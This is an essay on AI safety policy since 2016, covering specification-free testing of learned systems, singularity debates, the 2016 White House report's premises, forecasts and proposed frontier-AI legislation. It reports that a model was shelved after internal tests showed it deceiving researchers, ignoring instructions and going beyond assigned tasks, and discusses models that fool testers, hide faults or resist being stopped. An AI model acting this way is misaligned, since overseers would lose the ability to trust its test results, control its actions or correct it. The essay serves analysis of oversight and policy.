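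One objection is that the older fields rely on a specification. The designers of a bridge know what load it has to carry. In Pittsburgh, Mike Wagner of Carnegie Mellon discussed the requirement that a car stop for pedestrians in a crosswalk. An engineer can write that requirement but cannot write down what every pedestrian looks like to a camera. The car learns that from examples, so engineers have no specification to check what it has learned against.

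Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, accepts that there is "no explicit specification of correctness" but argues that engineers can still detect bad behaviour. He keeps the traditional procedure, in which engineers define the conditions of use, divide them into scenarios, analyse the hazards in each and decide what risk is acceptable. He would change the machine learning by deliberately collecting data to cover every scenario. Developers usually take data from wherever they can, and learning theory then guarantees accuracy only on inputs drawn from the same distribution as that data.

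He would also check how the learned function f behaves between neighbouring examples. If two examples, x₁ and x₂, are mixed in the proportions α and 1−α, the output f(αx₁ + (1−α)x₂) should stay close to the same mixture of their outputs, αf(x₁) + (1−α)f(x₂), for every α between 0 and 1. A large gap suggests that the function behaves erratically where there are no data. Dietterich warns that the available methods for calculating this may not work for large systems, and that no single check is enough to ensure safety.

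After deployment, he would look for near misses, including some the car would not detect. Suppose a car must stay two metres away from people. If a pedestrian sees it coming and jumps aside, the car records that it kept its distance. To detect the danger, the software has to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still.

Felten proposed something similar in his Senate testimony, in more detail than in any surviving remark from the workshops. He wrote that examining a system beforehand cannot reveal everything it will do, so developers should state which safety, fairness or compliance properties it has and under what operating conditions. They should support these claims with design reviews, laboratory tests, automated analysis and monitoring during use. His approach largely answers the objection because it requires only a partial specification. A company can claim,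 and test, that its car brakes for people on foot in daylight at under 30 miles an hour without having a complete definition of a pedestrian. Felten acknowledged that much work remained before the approach could become routine.

This approach works much less well for general-purpose AI. Dietterich points out that such systems have no defined conditions of use outside narrow applications, that the range of possible harms is very wide, and that the technology keeps changing. A developer can list the scenarios for a lorry on a motorway, but can hardly do the same for a model that will attempt almost anything its users ask.

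### A model that did not meet the bar

OpenAI had to make a decision of this kind in September 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company had confirmed it would not release its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarised a more detailed Wall Street Journal report. The model was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, but in internal tests it did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

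OpenAI lacked justified confidence in the model and did not deploy it, which is close to what the Subcommittee had asked for in 2016. The case also supports Felten's concern about AI that "gets smarter", since the model's main attraction was its independence and it failed largely on control. But OpenAI set the standards, ran the tests and made the decision itself, and no federal law required it to withhold the model. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

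The reported deception is a problem for the idea of justified confidence. An aircraft wing performs the same whether or not an inspector is watching. If a model can deceive the people testing it, a good result may mean that it is safe or only that it has learned to look safe, and more tests of the same kind will not distinguish between the two. The closest example in the October report is a cleaning robot that might cover up a mess, or hide when people are around so that they cannot point out a new one.

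## Whether long-term risk should change present policy

Much of the public discussion of AI in 2016 was about the fear that machines would one day exceed human abilities and escape human control. The only record of Felten's opinion on this from that year is the Pittsburgh attendee's second-hand report that Felten thought neither "robot apocalypses" nor "mass unemployment" likely. The attendee gave no reasons for this view and did not say whether Felten thought a catastrophe was impossible, improbable or just too far off to plan for.

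Most of the Pittsburgh audience seems to have agreed with him. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft called superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, the elephant in the room. The audience was amused, but he added that some experts were worried. Claire Le Goues of Carnegie Mellon wanted to deal with existing problems before anyone talked about Skynet, the murderous computer system in the Terminator films. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks from technology, warned that even a slight mismatch between an AI's values and ours could end very badly, but nobody asked him about this in the panel that followed.

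The attendee complained that none of these people seemed to know the actual arguments about controlling very advanced AI. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence. But the attendee had talked to only about a dozen people from outside the organisations that work on such risks, and later admitted not having asked any of them directly.

The attitude in Pittsburgh had also appeared in Seattle, where Oren Etzioni argued, as Conn reported, that there was plenty of time to deal with general intelligence later. After watching four of the workshops, Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, remarked on how often researchers insisted on discussing only short-term issues and then described problems of control, transparency and bias that would also arise with more advanced systems.

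### Felten's case against the singularity

In his 2017 interview with Princeton University, Felten traced the government's interest in superhuman machines to warnings from people such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, and to "an institutional sense that we need to look into this". He did not say whether he shared the worry. His other remarks after leaving government were optimistic. The Daily Princetonian (2017) reported that he argued the benefits of AI and automation outweigh the drawbacks. He told Princeton Alumni Weekly that he worried less about a lack of jobs than about workers having the wrong skills, which is consistent with the attendee's note on unemployment.

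Felten discussed superintelligence in a series of posts in January 2018 on Freedom to Tinker, the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, which he directed. In the first, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he called himself a "Singularity skeptic". The singularity is a hypothetical moment when machine intelligence grows explosively and changes human life forever. The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still.

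Felten replied in his second post, also published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, that this depends on how hard it is to design better machines. He gave the example of chess, where computers and algorithms improved exponentially over more than 30 years but the ratings of the best programs rose in almost a straight line. These were Elo ratings, in which a player with a 100-point lead is expected to take 64 per cent of the points against an opponent.

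If machine intelligence, I, improves at a rate proportional to I, it grows exponentially. If the rate is proportional to I², I becomes infinite on a definite date, which would be a literal singularity. Felten suggested that the rate might be proportional to log I, in which case I grows roughly like t log t, where t is time, which is barely faster than a straight line. He acknowledged that nobody knows which law holds, but thought that people who predict an intelligence explosion have the burden of proof. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, also argues that the case for an explosion rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth.

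Some readers objected that Felten's result depended on the scale. In *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he agreed that exponentiating Elo ratings gives an equivalent scale on which chess programs improve exponentially. He preferred Elo because chess officials had chosen it long before the debate about AI. That is a fair defence for chess, but general intelligence has no such accepted scale. If we also exponentiate intelligence, I, Felten's t log t becomes roughly t to the power t, which outgrows any exponential. Changing the scale changes neither the machines nor the dates, so we cannot infer from the shape of the curve whether people would keep control.

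Chess skill also has a limit, which is perfect play, and Felten thought the best programs were only about 100 to 200 Elo points below it. We have no comparable reason to think machine design will soon reach a limit.

Paul Christiano, who had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei and others, made a different objection in a comment on the first post. Felten had written that virtually nothing grows faster than exponentially over time. Christiano pointed out that human population growth had accelerated from 0.001 per cent a year to 0.01, 0.1 and eventually 1 per cent. He thought that if economic growth rose to 10 or 100 per cent a year, most people would call it a singularity even though nothing had become infinite. I think Christiano is right about this. Felten's argument is a reason not to take an explosion for granted, but a much slower acceleration could still be dangerous.

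In *Singularity Skepticism 4*, again from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Felten considered tasks such as recognising faces, where AI adds nothing until it makes fewer errors than people. Its value then jumps, and soon levels off as the remaining errors disappear. One reader replied that such a jump in nearly every field would itself change human life. This objection depends on how different tasks are connected, which Felten had promised to discuss, but the series seems to have ended with this post.

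His view does not appear to have changed. Felten's slides, *AI 101*, describe General AI with the phrases "Not much progress" and "some hysteria". They seem to come from a conference at Duke University on 4 May 2018 (Duke Initiative for Science & Society, *AI in the Administrative State*, 2018). That was before large language models became widely used, and he does not seem to have published anything on the question since.

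### The argument in the October report

The official position was more cautious than the jokes in Pittsburgh. In its October report, the National Science and Technology Council attributed the assessment of long-term risk to its Committee on Technology, the senior body that reviewed the Subcommittee's work. The argument has four premises:

1. General AI will not arrive for at least decades.
2. The right policies for the near and medium term are almost exactly the same whether or not the fears are justified.
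3. Dealing with present problems of security, privacy and safety is the best way to build the capacity to deal with later ones.
4. Research on longer-term capabilities, together with monitoring of progress, can take care of what remains.

The committee concluded that concerns about superintelligent General AI "should have little impact on current policy", though it thought them worth some attention. A footnote leaves open whether an intelligence explosion is possible. Machine intelligence might instead keep rising gradually after passing human intelligence.

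MIRI, an organisation devoted to this risk, called the result "very promising" and the recommendations on general AI reasonable. It was pleased that the White House had discussed the subject seriously and had recommended research on longer-term capabilities. MIRI had also asked for research and opposed broad regulation, so the committee's conclusion conflicted little with its own position.

### How far off is General AI?

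In the covering letter, Holdren and Smith wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match people's general intelligence within 20 years, or by October 2036. The report cites a consensus of private-sector experts and a long history of excessive optimism. In 1957, for example, the AI pioneer Herb Simon predicted that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years.

The report also cites a survey with different results. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 to give the years by which there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance that AI could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Of those invited, 170 replied. The last column below shows an estimate of the chance for 2036, based on a straight line between the 10 and 50 per cent dates. For all respondents,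 the estimate is 10 + 40 × 14/18, or about 41 per cent.

| Group (replies) | 10% | 50% | 90% | Implied chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (43) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 31% |
| Conferences on general AI (72) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 41% |
| Greek AI association (26) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 31% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors (29) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 28% |
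| All (170) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 41% |

The survey has weaknesses. The people at the conferences on general AI, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies, were probably more inclined than most to expect it. Being able to do most professions is also a less demanding standard than the Subcommittee's definition of General AI. But even the most-cited authors gave a chance of more than a quarter, which few people would call very unlikely. The Subcommittee reasonably called the survey's predictions highly uncertain, and it cited a review in which technology forecasts more than ten years ahead rarely did better than a coin flip. That finding is as much a reason to distrust the letter as it is to distrust early dates.

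The October report also leaves out the survey's question about danger. On average, Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave an 18 per cent chance that the long-run effect of such AI would be extremely bad, a category that included existential catastrophe. The most-cited authors gave 8 per cent. The risk matters as much for policy as the date, because a modest chance of an enormous loss can justify substantial preparation.

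Forecasters still disagree about when AI will outperform human experts. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, which bears directly on Felten's question about machine design. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives much later dates. The institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have outstanding records of prediction.

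The panel answered in April and May, before the rapid progress of that summer and autumn, so I give its dates somewhat less weight. "At least decades" was a good forecast in 2016 if the panel is right, but General AI could arrive within about 12 years of the report if the AI Futures Project is right. The first premise was a reasonable best guess that the government stated too confidently, and it is no longer a safe basis for policy.

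### The same policies either way?

The second premise fails if a policy is worth adopting only when the fears are justified, or only when they are not. Better computer security and careful testing are worthwhile either way. The case for funding AI research is less clear. The Subcommittee recommended a steady increase, and quoted Jason Furman as saying that his biggest worry about AI was not having enough of it. If the fears are baseless, faster progress is mostly good. If they are justified, faster progress also leaves less time to learn how to control the machines, and the share of funding that goes to that problem, which the Subcommittee did not propose, matters much more.

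With General AI decades away, the difference was small. It is much larger in the legislation that Dario Amodei, by then head of Anthropic, outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, which could also help against present dangers such as cyberattacks. He also wanted the government to be able to block risky training, and he suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

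The waiting period is aimed at the process Good described, in which machines improve their successors faster than people can check them. If that danger is not real, the wait mostly delays useful products, since it makes little sense as a response to ordinary product faults. A government might use the power to block training against a model that could help people make weapons, but much of the argument for that power also rests on loss of control.

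Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. A rich laboratory can afford assessments and delays that might ruin a smaller rival, so even people who accept the danger should answer the objection. But how much we should tolerate rules that protect big companies depends on how likely and how near the danger is.

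In 2016 a compulsory wait would have been pointless because no model could do much to build its successor. People who feared superintelligence and people who dismissed it could therefore support nearly the same policies. The second premise was plausible only because the first seemed true, so it adds little independent support. Amodei, for example, thought in Pittsburgh that it was too early to work directly on long-term concerns, but ten years later he wanted a law that addressed them.

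### Learning from present systems

In 2016 Amodei wanted to start with existing systems because researchers can look for reward hacking in them, try a remedy and test them again. He called this the "empirical feedback loop". But in the conversation that Conn published that August, he also said that we might eventually face extreme scenarios and that he was glad somebody was thinking about them. He saw them as the cleaning robot's problems in a far more powerful system, and said he differed from people such as Nick Bostrom mainly over tactics.

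Bostrom's answer to the request for information partly supports the third premise. He proposed four research topics, according to the extracts that MIRI published. Two of them, scalable oversight and reward hacking, were also on Amodei's list. The other two were value learning, which means working out what people want when they are not perfectly rational and give no direct feedback, and interruptibility, which means making sure that a machine has no incentive to resist being stopped. Ordinary safety work in 2016 could easily have neglected interruptibility, because the systems of the time were hardly capable of resisting.

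Andrew Critch of MIRI found a more serious gap. In his response, he wrote that machine-learning researchers often build something and see what happens, and that nobody should develop superintelligent machines that way. He wanted them to learn from computer security, where people spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems. Learning from failures works only if researchers notice them and can recover. A very capable system might hide its faults or do irreversible damage the first time. Work on present systems builds tools and experience, as the Subcommittee said, but those tools may fail on very capable systems, where people need them most.

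Not all respondents accepted that there was anything to prepare for. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI assume machines can become sentient. Nate Soares of MIRI had already rejected that version of the fear. He worried that a machine, conscious or not, might be too effective at pursuing the goals people gave it when those were not quite the goals they intended.

### Watching for milestones

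The fourth premise depends on seeing General AI coming. President Obama told the magazine Wired much the same. He saw some prudence in thinking about benchmarks that would show general intelligence on the horizon, so that later generations could "see it coming and figure it out". At the workshops and related meetings, officials asked researchers how the government could recognise such a milestone. The National Science and Technology Council sorted the answers into three kinds:

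- Broader, less structured tasks. Narrow AI gradually widens until one system can do many loosely defined jobs. An example would be a robot as capable as a person at the full range of routine housecleaning.
- Unified methods. A single method that replaced several of the separate techniques of 2016 would be a sign of progress.
- Specific technical challenges, above all transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned to new tasks. A model trained to translate English into Spanish might then learn much faster to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

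Large language models have since passed the milestones for methods and transfer. One general approach, training a large network to predict text, now produces systems that translate, write poems and program computers. No robot can yet do all the housework, so an official waiting for that milestone would have concluded that General AI was still far away, while one watching for transfer learning would have raised the alarm years ago. The Subcommittee also did not say what the government should do when somebody reached a milestone.

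Under Recommendation 10, the Subcommittee was to monitor AI, report regularly to senior officials, update the list of milestones and consider reporting to the public. This gave its members a long-term task about three months before the administration ended. The Subcommittee outlived the Obama administration, but no public series of reports on milestones seems to have followed. Recommendation 11 called for monitoring AI in other countries, and a commission set up by Congress did part of that work in 2021 by comparing American and Chinese progress.

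In Recommendation 12, the Subcommittee asked industry to keep the government informed about its progress, including how soon it might reach a milestone. The Subcommittee relied on companies to cooperate, though it had noticed that competition might make them more secretive. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results, but President Trump rescinded the order. Amodei's proposal to put evaluators inside the laboratories would give the government a more direct source of information than either approach.
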